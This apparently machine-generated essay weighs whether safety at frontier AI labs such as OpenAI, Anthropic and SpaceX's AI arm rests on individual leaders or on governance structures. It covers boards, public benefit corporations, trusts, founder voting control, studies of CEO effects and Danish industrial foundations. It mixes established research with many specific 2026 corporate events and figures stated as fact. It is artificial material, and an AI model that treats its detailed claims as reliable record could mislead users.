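# How far frontier AI safety depends on individual leaders and how far on institutional structure

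## Who can decide on safety inside a frontier AI company

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American-owned examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet), Meta and SpaceXAI. All of them have made safety commitments, which are public promises to do or not do something for the sake of safety, whether or not the law enforces them. Much of the detail is in each lab's safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for, what safeguards each one requires and who decides. The labs wrote these frameworks and can usually rewrite them, so the frameworks' value depends on who holds power inside the company, and on whether that power belongs to a person, who may leave or change their mind, or to an institution that will outlast them.

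The hardest decision under any safety framework is whether to release a model that has turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a notice of September 1, 2026, concerns one such model. OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had put in that category, which requires stronger safeguards. Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, weighing the risk of giving attackers a powerful tool against the risk of losing revenue and letting rivals catch up.

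### The safety team and the chief executive

The people who know most about a model's dangers have the least formal power over it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Safety staff can test, object and ultimately resign, but management can move them elsewhere. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, a chief executive can ordinarily reorganise staff without anyone's consent.

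The chief executive also controls budgets, timetables and much of the information that reaches the board. Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, and it has to base that decision largely on this information. OpenAI's directors fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to remove him, but he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors.

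Anthropic's prospectus, which described the company to investors before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. A prospectus deals with securities, so an internal rule may well exist, but investors cannot hold the company to a rule they have not seen.

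### What directors owe, and to whom

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Directors owe a duty of care, to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Shareholders can sue over a breach, but they seldom win on the substance of a business decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a choice that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board is therefore fairly safe from shareholder lawsuits if it holds back a dangerous model and can connect the delay to the company's long-run interest, or if it releases the model after a proper discussion.

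OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three interests that Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

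Directors of a public benefit corporation have a great deal of room in how they balance profit against other interests. They may give up profit for safety, but they don't have to give up any set amount or put safety first. Under Delaware's statute, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Customers, employees and people harmed by a model cannot. A stockholder who sues must show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that legal scholars doubt these suits can restrain directors who choose to sacrifice everyone but the shareholders. It also reports doubts that the corporate form adds much, since the business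 judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who take wider interests into account.

The second doubt seems to me overstated in one respect

Many directors believe they must maximise the share price, and a colleague who wants to delay a release can answer them by pointing to the charter.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes, and typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. This matters for OpenAI because a nonprofit controls its commercial company.

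### Who stands above the board

Directors answer to whoever can replace them. At several labs, that is a controlling founder, who has enough votes, alone or with co-founders, to decide shareholder questions. Founders usually hold this control through dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others. A February report on SpaceX's plans to go public names Meta and Alphabet among the companies that use it (Fortune, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

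SpaceX became a frontier lab in February 2026, when it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it went public in June at a value of more than $2 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*). Musk is its chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, so a safety question escalated to any of these offices goes to him. Only the holders of the high-vote Class B shares can remove him, and he owns most of those shares. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) concludes that only he can dismiss himself.

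Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large American investors, objected to the structure in a letter to Musk and his board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It pointed out that the structure had no time-based sunset clause, which would end the special votes after a set number of years. It also objected to a planned bylaw under which a shareholder would need 3% of the company to sue on its behalf. At a valuation of $2 trillion, that is $60 billion of stock, so hardly anyone could take SpaceX's directors to court, even though they still owe duties under such a rule.

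OpenAI and Anthropic instead each have a mission guardian, a person or body that investors did not choose and that can put the company's mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds 26% of the commercial company and appoints and removes all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

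Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. A company of seven co-founders holds the founder share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic's lawyers describe the trust as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting their duties. They say the company and large, long-standing stockholders can sue instead. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders have little reason to sue trustees who permit an unsafe but profitable strategy. The trust agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together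 overrule the trust.

Final control in December 2026 looks like this:

| Company | Who holds final control | Through what | Who can remove them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director | No investor; attorneys general can go to court |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust and seven co-founders, jointly | Four of seven board seats; 50.1% of general votes | Trustees elect their successors; founders and employees together can overrule them |
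| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | High-vote shares | Nobody, while they keep their shares and vote together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% of votes | Nobody, while he keeps his shares |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | More than 80% of SpaceX's votes, by the count of Landymore and others | Musk |

### The state

Governments have authority over all of these people. In the most direct example so far, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, used their position to negotiate terms for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's memorandum with California includes the foundation's power over the board and the committee's power to halt a release. On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must also put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns, which the public benefit form alone would not have required. These terms can change.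 One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a good share price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

Attorneys general have no comparable power over Meta or SpaceX, where no charity owns the controlling stake. A national government has wider powers over every lab, as a lawmaker and as a customer. It can forbid a release that the chief executive wants, or press for a use that the company's safety policy prohibits. Voters in a democracy can replace the officials who do this, but rarely in time to affect a particular release.

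### Two counterfactuals

Safety depends on a company's leader to the extent that the company's safety decisions would change if someone else ran it under the same structure. It depends on structure to the extent that those decisions would change if the same leader worked under a different structure. Safety can depend heavily on both at once.

Real companies seldom offer a clean comparison, but Musk comes close because he runs two with very different voting rules. He controls more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX and about a fifth at Tesla, according to *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk favoured merging the two, but he recused himself from the talks, which collapsed in December 2026 after the committees bargaining for each company disagreed over price. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what his votes can achieve when he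 uses them.

The two influences can also multiply each other. Suppose that a leader, left alone, would hold back a dangerous model with probability *p*, that outside shareholders would do so with probability *m*, and that the leader's wishes carry a weight *e* between 0 and 1. The chance that the company holds the model back is then

*e* × *p* + (1 − *e*) × *m*.

In an invented example, a careful leader has a *p* of 0.9, a careless one has 0.2, and the shareholders' *m* is 0.4. If the leader is firmly in control (*e* = 0.9), the company holds the model back 85% of the time under the careful leader and 22% under the careless one. If the leader is weak (*e* = 0.2), the figures are 50% and 36%. Replacing the careless leader with the careful one raises the rate by 63 percentage points in the first structure and 14 in the second. Strengthening the leader's control raises it by 35 points if the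 leader is careful and lowers it by 14 if not. The structure doesn't contribute a fixed percentage of safety, because its effect depends on who is using it.

It is also hard to separate the influence of leaders from that of structures because leaders often design the structures that later govern them. Before Anthropic listed, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. If Anthropic one day holds back a lucrative model because directors chosen by its trustees insist, one could credit the trust or the people who set it up. Musk's views on his own power have varied with the company. In 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes, enough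 for influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned." At SpaceX he accepted no such limit. The most informative cases are those where someone else imposed the structure, as the attorneys general partly did at OpenAI, or where the designer has left and the structure remains.

There are three competing views of who decides. One is that the leader does, and formal structures mostly reflect what the leader wanted. Another is that trusts, foundations and boards decide, because they determine what a leader may do and who can replace the leader. The third is that money, staff and rivals override both, as OpenAI's directors found when they fired Sam Altman in 2023.

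It is easier to tell whether safety depends on leaders or on structure when a company's promises are hard to keep, because a company will keep an easy promise under almost any leader or structure. Three things make promises harder to keep. A change of leadership removes the person who made the promise but leaves the structure in place. Investors and competitors put pressure on the company to break it. A government may also demand that the company break it, with penalties that no founder, trustee or director can overrule.

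## The case that the person in charge decides

A trust, charter or safety committee has no effect until somebody uses it, and the chief executive largely determines whether anyone gets the chance. Long before a release reaches the board, a frontier lab has chosen which dangers to test for, how much time and computing power to give the tests, and whether to treat an ambiguous result as a warning. The chief executive makes those choices or appoints the people who do. If the chief executive doesn't care about safety, the directors will see only the last of many bad decisions. The formal checks will seldom have much to catch under a leader who does care.

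Character still matters when trustees have the final say. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee Anthropic's most consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." A trust agreement can give trustees the power to replace directors, but it cannot make them willing to use that power against founders they admire, with billions of dollars at stake. This claim is broader than the one about chief executives, and it partly supports the case for institutional structure, because if the trustees' character matters, so do the rules for choosing them.

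Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes his own position in similar terms. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He proposed regulation as the remedy. Anthropic already had its trust by then, so he evidently did not think the trust had solved the problem. His critics distrust such statements. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to have open-source models regulated out of existence. But Amodei's career fits the view that individuals matter, since he left a vice presidency at OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic with a few people who shared his convictions.

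### Two labs under the same pressure

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt takes the argument furthest in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, which compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Department of Defense. The demands led to a confrontation with Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had the most elaborate arrangements of any frontier lab for protecting its mission. Anthropic, whose arrangements were less elaborate but whose leader was willing to risk the whole business, did. Goldblatt concludes that the difference came from "leadership conviction, not corporate form."

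Goldblatt also explains why people should have expected OpenAI's structure to disappoint. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary businesses that want to add a social purpose. Their directors start with a duty to pursue profit, and the law protects them if they depart from it for the sake of that purpose. OpenAI instead started with a mission and adopted the form to make profit legitimate, so the same protection now covers directors who depart from the mission for the sake of profit. Delaware also lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which he argues are the decisions a mission-led company most needs to police. And a purpose as broad as the good of humanity gives a court no benchmark for judging whether directors struck a reasonable balance.

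OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general partly answers this objection, since it puts the mission first on safety and security questions. But the objection still applies to decisions that nobody has labelled as safety questions, such as a launch date or the terms of a contract. Goldblatt names three dangers that even a stricter law would not address: commercial pressure that builds up without ever triggering a formal check, a government too strong for any company to resist, and an executive who goes around the governance process. He still thinks structure can make a failure visible and attach consequences to it, which gives outsiders something to respond to.

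The company with more structure resisted less, which counts against the view that an elaborate structure is enough. The comparison is much weaker evidence that structure is irrelevant. It covers only resistance that was visible, at only two companies, which differed in their staff, customers and histories as well as their leaders. Amodei also needed directors who would let him take the risk, and Anthropic's charter and trust may have made that easier for them. A leader with the same convictions might have lost the argument, or the job, at a company whose directors answered only to investors.

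### Managers who change employers

Economists and management scholars have studied the influence of leaders across thousands of firms, and they all face the difficulty that companies do not change leaders at random. A board often dismisses a chief executive after a run of bad years, and better years tend to follow bad ones whoever takes over. In other cases, the board has already decided to cut costs and hires somebody known for doing so. Either way, the company's results shift when the leader changes, although the new leader may have contributed little.

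Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to isolate the manager's contribution by following people from one employer to the next. They found slightly more than 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. About 600 firms were in the sample. For each policy *y*, such as borrowing or the number of acquisitions, they estimated

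*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ₜ + *γ*ᵢ + *βX*ᵢₜ + *λ* + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *α*ₜ stands for whatever affected all firms in year *t*, *γ*ᵢ for the lasting character of firm *i*, *X*ᵢₜ for its changing circumstances, such as size and cash flow, and *ε*ᵢₜ for everything unexplained. The term of interest, *λ*, stands for the managers. It is large if a firm made unusually many acquisitions while a certain manager was there and the manager's next firm did too.

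Adding the managers raised the share of variation that the model explained by more than four percentage points on average. The share rose from 25% to 36% for acquisitions, but only from 39% to 41% for borrowing. A manager at the 75th percentile raised a firm's return on assets by about three percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by as much. As a check, Bertrand and Schoar dated each manager's arrival at the second firm three years too early. The link between the manager's earlier record and the second firm's policies almost disappeared, which suggests that the policies changed after the manager arrived. They did not present any of these results as causal estimates, because boards choose whom to hire.

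Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated the analysis behind these results and mostly found weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to firms where those managers had never worked, and the fictitious careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Much of managers' apparent influence may therefore come from the statistical method.

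*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) studied chief executive departures that boards had not chosen. An early version, which Small (2011) introduced on a Harvard Law School forum in *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and used deaths, health problems and, in some analyses, ordinary retirements. It found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after these departures. When boards had chosen to replace the chief executive, company policy did change more than usual, and it changed most where the board probably had many candidates. Fee and colleagues infer that leaders do influence policy, in ways the board foresees when it hires them. If so, much of the credit for these changes belongs to whoever appoints the leader.

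### Deaths and hospital stays

A sudden death is better evidence of a leader's effect than an ordinary succession because nobody chose its timing. If the firm's performance then changes more than that of similar firms, the loss of its leader is the most likely cause. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) identified 449 deaths of serving chief executives at listed American firms between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden, for instance in car or plane crashes.

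After a sudden death, the share price fell by an average of 1.0% over four days, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But in a tenth of cases it fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Investors evidently thought some of these people were hard to replace and preferred the likely successors of others. Their judgments mostly proved right. Over the next three years, the third of firms with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

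These findings help explain why Fee and colleagues found so little. They pooled sudden deaths with those that followed an illness, in a sample of 109. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual change in operating performance after the slower deaths, either on average or in how widely firms differed. Half of the illnesses whose start they could date lasted more than 137 days, which gave the company time to prepare. A long illness also reintroduces choice, because a sick executive who stays for months has decided to stay and the board has allowed it.

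In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon studied firms whose leaders were in hospital, and so absent but not replaced. They matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay cut a firm's operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager went to hospital. Because trouble at a firm might make its leader ill, the researchers also looked separately at illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, and at the deadliest diseases, for which nobody delays treatment until work is quiet. The results held. They show that a company does worse when its leader is away, but not that a different leader would have run it differently, which is the question that matters for safety.

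### Leaders of countries

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the same idea to heads of government, whose formal powers vary far more than those of chief executives. Between 1945 and 2000, 105 leaders died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since trouble in a country can provoke an assassination. They could measure economic growth around 57 of the remaining deaths, all from illness or accident, and compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

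If leaders made no difference, growth would change across these deaths no more than it usually does in the same country. Jones and Olken express the comparison as a ratio, *J*, which would then be close to 1. They found a *J* of 1.31, so the changes in growth had 31% more variance than normal. From this they calculated the influence of leaders, *θ*:

*θ*² = (*J* − 1) × *σ*² / (*T* × (1 − *ρ*))

In this formula *σ* is the normal variation in annual growth (six percentage points), *T* is the five-year window, and *ρ* is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If *ρ* is zero, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the effect is larger. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.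 Growth fell in other countries after their leaders died, and across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero.

Jones and Olken found the effect only in autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature had the most influence.

### How much of this is luck

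A chief executive serves for only a few years, and a few lucky years can look like skill. This is a particular problem for the many studies that divide the differences in firms' performance into shares due to the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. Estimates of the chief executive's share, called the CEO effect, are often near 15%. Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested the method by replacing firms' real profits with random numbers. The chief executives could not have influenced these numbers, but the method still produced most of the usual CEO effect.

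Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, reproduced his result and then changed the calculation. They objected that a statistical model always explains more when a researcher adds variables, even useless ones, and that a separate variable for each of 3,627 chief executives adds a great many. They corrected for this in two ways, by adjusting for the number of variables and by using a multilevel model, which accounts for the grouping of chief executives within firms and firms within industries.

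| Calculation | CEO effect in real data | CEO effect in random data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitza, unadjusted | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, unadjusted | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted for number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The reply deals well with luck that varies independently from year to year, which is the kind the random numbers simulated. But real luck often lasts longer. A boom in demand for a company's products can last through one leader's whole term and end under the next. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that his conclusion holds under the more advanced methods if one makes realistic assumptions about chance. The size of the CEO effect is therefore unsettled. The dispute casts less doubt on the studies of sudden deaths, because they don't credit a leader with everything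 that happened during his or her term.

Even where leaders clearly matter as a group, it can be hard to say which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual national leaders contributed to economic growth and found few statistically significant effects. Judging the head of a frontier lab from a handful of safety decisions, most of them made in private, is unlikely to be easier.

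### Power makes results more variable

In several of these studies, leaders matter more where fewer people can stop them. The autocrats in Jones and Olken's data are the clearest example. Bennedsen and colleagues found large effects in family firms and in firms without boards. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that managers influence how much a company's shares move with the market, and that this influence is stronger in small firms and those without an independent board. The CEO effect also differs between countries (Quigley 2021), as one would expect if law and custom constrain executives more in some places than in others.

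Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested the idea directly in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005). They treated chief executives as powerful if, for example, they had founded the company or were the only insiders on its board, and found that stock returns varied more at firms with powerful chief executives. Jenter and colleagues found something similar when they studied founders who died suddenly. The share price fell by an average of 5.9% when the founder was under 59 and rose by an average of 7.0% when the founder was over 65. The gap between the two age groups was about thirteen points for founders and eight for chief executives in general. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be more entrenched, meaning protected from removal whatever their performance, and that this amplifies the effects of both high and low ability.

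Powerful leaders therefore need not be worse than others on average, but their companies' outcomes vary more, as in the earlier invented example of the careful and the careless leader.

### Leaders whom nobody filtered

Gautam Mukunda, a political scientist, argues in *Indispensable* (2012) that most organisations put candidates for the top job through years of scrutiny, during which superiors and colleagues weed out people with strange judgement or unusual aims. Those who remain, whom he calls filtered leaders, are competent and rather alike, so it makes little difference which of them gets the job. Unfiltered leaders arrive by a shorter route, such as an inheritance, a coup or a sudden vacancy, before anyone has had time to find out what they are like. They include more of the very best and more of the very worst than filtered leaders do. Mukunda found this pattern among American presidents,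 with Abraham Lincoln as his prime example of a brilliant unfiltered leader.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies may have a second explanation. Jones and Olken point out that their test will find nothing if successive leaders are much alike, even if each has great influence. Democratic leaders may therefore be tightly constrained, or parties and voters may keep choosing similar people. There is a little evidence that selection matters. Autocrats who had seized power seemed to matter somewhat more than those who had been elected or chosen by a predecessor or ruling party, although the strength of that result depends on the statistical test.

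A company doesn't select its own founders. Investors, recruits and customers do to some extent, but mainly for the ability to raise money, attract talent and sell a product. Those abilities reveal little about what a founder would do with a model that was both lucrative and dangerous. Amodei is a partial exception, because he rose to a senior post at OpenAI before he started Anthropic.

A long corporate career would probably weed out most people prepared to risk their company on a principle, as Goldblatt says Amodei was, and many of those prepared to endanger everyone else. A founder's successor who comes up through the ranks will therefore probably be more conventional, which would be reassuring for safety after a reckless founder but worrying after a careful one.

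### From profits to safety

None of these studies measured safety. The finding about constraints carries over best, because its logic does not depend on which outcome is measured. Leaders who differ in how much risk they accept will make different safety decisions to the extent that they are free to act on their preferences. A leader's influence may even be easier to see in safety than in profits, since market luck affects annual results far more than it affects a chief executive's decision to delay a release.

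The size of the effect in these studies does not carry over to frontier labs. In Bertrand and Schoar's study, managers seemed to affect acquisitions far more than borrowing. Jones and Olken found that the deaths of autocrats changed inflation, but found only ambiguous changes in fiscal and trade policy and no unusual change in wars. So a leader may dominate one kind of decision and hardly affect another. Frontier labs also have characteristics that suggest opposite conclusions about how much their leaders matter. After leaders died suddenly, share prices fell by 6.7% on average in the smallest third of firms and rose by 1.6% in the largest third, which suggests that leaders are easier to replace at big companies. But share prices fell by 4.0% at firms that had gone public within the previous six years, and SpaceX and Anthropic are both very large and newly listed.

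The labels "good" and "bad" also do not carry over to AI safety, because share prices measure what a leader is worth to shareholders. A chief executive who kept withholding profitable models to protect the public might well look bad by this measure, and the share price might rise on news of their death.

Variability among leaders also harms the public more than it harms investors. An investor can own shares in many companies and let the brilliant founders make up for the terrible ones, but one lab's caution does not undo a disaster that another has caused. If, for illustration, five labs each had an all-powerful leader, and each leader independently had a one-in-five chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 67%.

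## The case that trusts, foundations and boards decide

If some lab is likely to have a reckless leader, the obvious remedy is to give leaders less power. Even founders who trust their own judgement have reasons to accept this. They will leave one day. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023) cites a finding that the average American chief executive's tenure had fallen from seven years to six. They may also change, since the founder of a cautious lab can come to see caution differently after years of competition and with a fortune in its shares. And subordinates may deceive them about how dangerous a model is. Advocates of institutional structure therefore want people with no financial stake in the company to hold power over its directors.

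In the earlier invented example, the careful leader would hold back a dangerous model 90% of the time with full control, and the careless leader 20%. Suppose a mission guardian blocks half of the dangerous releases that the leader approves. Those figures rise to 95% and 60%, so the gap between the leaders shrinks from 70 percentage points to 35. But the guardian has to know about the danger. If the careless leader conceals it half the time, the guardian blocks only a quarter of the dangerous releases that leader approves, and the company holds the model back 40% of the time instead of 60%.

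### A different kind of stockholder

In September 2023, Anthropic published its reasons for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They begin with externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people outside it. A customer can refuse a lab's terms, but members of the public have no contract with the lab and so cannot charge it for the risks it exposes them to. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities on an unprecedented scale. It thought ordinary corporate governance would handle them badly because every form of accountability in it favours shareholders, and companies often pay directors in shares. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to weigh the public interest, but it gave nobody outside the company the power to make them do so.

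Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to give the company's directors a reason to care what financially disinterested trustees think, because the trustees elect some of those directors. Anthropic intended the trust for rare, extreme events and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business, where the company saw little conflict between safety and profit. For example, the trust could give the company's leaders an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than hurry to be first to market.

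Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explained a month later in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders wanted a legal commitment because the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI companies. Under the 2023 terms, trustees served for one year at a time, so that their fellow trustees would keep reassessing them, and chose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They could ask for any information reasonably suited to their task, although the company could withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. They therefore depended for much of their information on the people they were supposed to check. They needed close contact with those people to know enough to be useful, but such contact also makes it harder to say no.

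The trust's designers allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic explained that people rarely get something like this right at the first attempt. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

### Who watches the managers

A standard objection among economists to weakening shareholders is that managers may serve themselves instead of the organisation, by overpaying themselves or working less hard. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. Shareholders have a reason to watch managers because their own money is at stake, whereas trustees without a stake lose no money if they neglect to do so.

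Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, reply that a sincere purpose can do much of what shareholders do. Managers can use it to choose between conflicting goals. Patagonia, a clothing company controlled by a trust, is expanding its repair and second-hand business because it puts the environment first, although it knows it will sell fewer new clothes as a result. Purpose can also motivate people, whereas bonuses tied to the share price may reduce the satisfaction they take in the work itself. Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms that linked a clear and authentic purpose to better financial results.

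Hwang and Lund's third mechanism is enforcement by employees. People who joined for the mission have a reason to resist managers who abandon it, and they should be more likely to succeed where shareholders are weak. In 2018, 450 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and Amazon refused. Their main example of success is the staff revolt that restored Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, which Hwang and Lund regard as a defence of the mission against directors with "bruised egos." That reading is hard to accept fully, because employees who are paid in shares have a financial reason to want a successful chief executive back. The directors also believed that they were defending the mission, so a shared purpose did not settle which side was right.

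Hwang and Lund think a mixture of strong purpose and weak shareholders best suits profitable businesses that need a lot of capital, especially if competition for customers and staff keeps the managers efficient. Frontier labs come close to that description. But the theory is about efficiency, and the competition that stops managers from wasting money may also push them to release an AI model too early.

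### Companies that outlived their founders

Northern Europe has far more experience than America with companies that answer to something other than investors. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit with no owners that controls a business, often because the founder gave it the shares. Its board follows a charter. Hwang and Lund report that Denmark has about 1,400 such foundations, whose companies account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity and more than 70% of the value of its stock market.

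*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others and found that foundations were unusually stable owners. Their companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. Foundation-owned companies in Denmark also have higher survival rates. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the evidence, calls the model financially sustainable, which is a weaker claim than saying it produces better returns than the alternatives. It adds that success requires good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted."

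Foundations have paid for much of this research. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed support from nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which the original article had left out. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records another grant to Thomsen of about a million kroner. The researchers say they worked without interference. A more serious problem is that founders choose which companies to give away and are more likely to give a foundation a sound business than a failing one. A sound business would probably have lasted longer under any owner. Low turnover among managers is also ambiguous evidence for safety, since a patient owner may keep a reckless chief executive as long as a careful one.

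These companies do show that a structure can outlast its designer by generations. Foundations have shaped the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk since the 1920s. They first owned its two rival predecessors, and a single foundation has controlled the company since 1989. Milton Hershey died in 1945, and the charitable trust he set up for a school still controls his chocolate company.

Fried and Reiter (2026), two Harvard legal scholars, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that neither Hershey nor Novo Nordisk should reassure investors in OpenAI. They point out that the Hershey trust, which has about 80% of the votes and appoints every director, exists to fund the school, so its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who sacrificed profit to some other cause. The directors serve an ordinary Delaware corporation and must put its stockholders first. Novo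 Nordisk's foundation aims to give the company a stable basis, which it does largely by keeping control, and to fund medical research, hospital research and good causes. Both missions need the company to be profitable, whereas OpenAI's mission may require it to abandon a profitable product.

Fried and Reiter are right about the main difference, but the interests of foundations and investors diverge more than this suggests. A controlling foundation can refuse a takeover that would make the other shareholders richer. In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company, and gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community. That dispute was over ownership, though, not whether to withhold a dangerous product. The record of industrial foundations is good evidence that a structure can preserve a company's independence, but almost no evidence that it can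 make a company forgo large profits for the sake of strangers.

### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only three firms that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians of a mission sharply at odds with the investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and an ice cream maker.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control of it through dual-class shares after it went public. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and, to secure the deal, agreed to share power with an independent board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board took primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark. Nine of its eleven members chose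 their own successors, and removing any of the nine required the consent of a majority of them.

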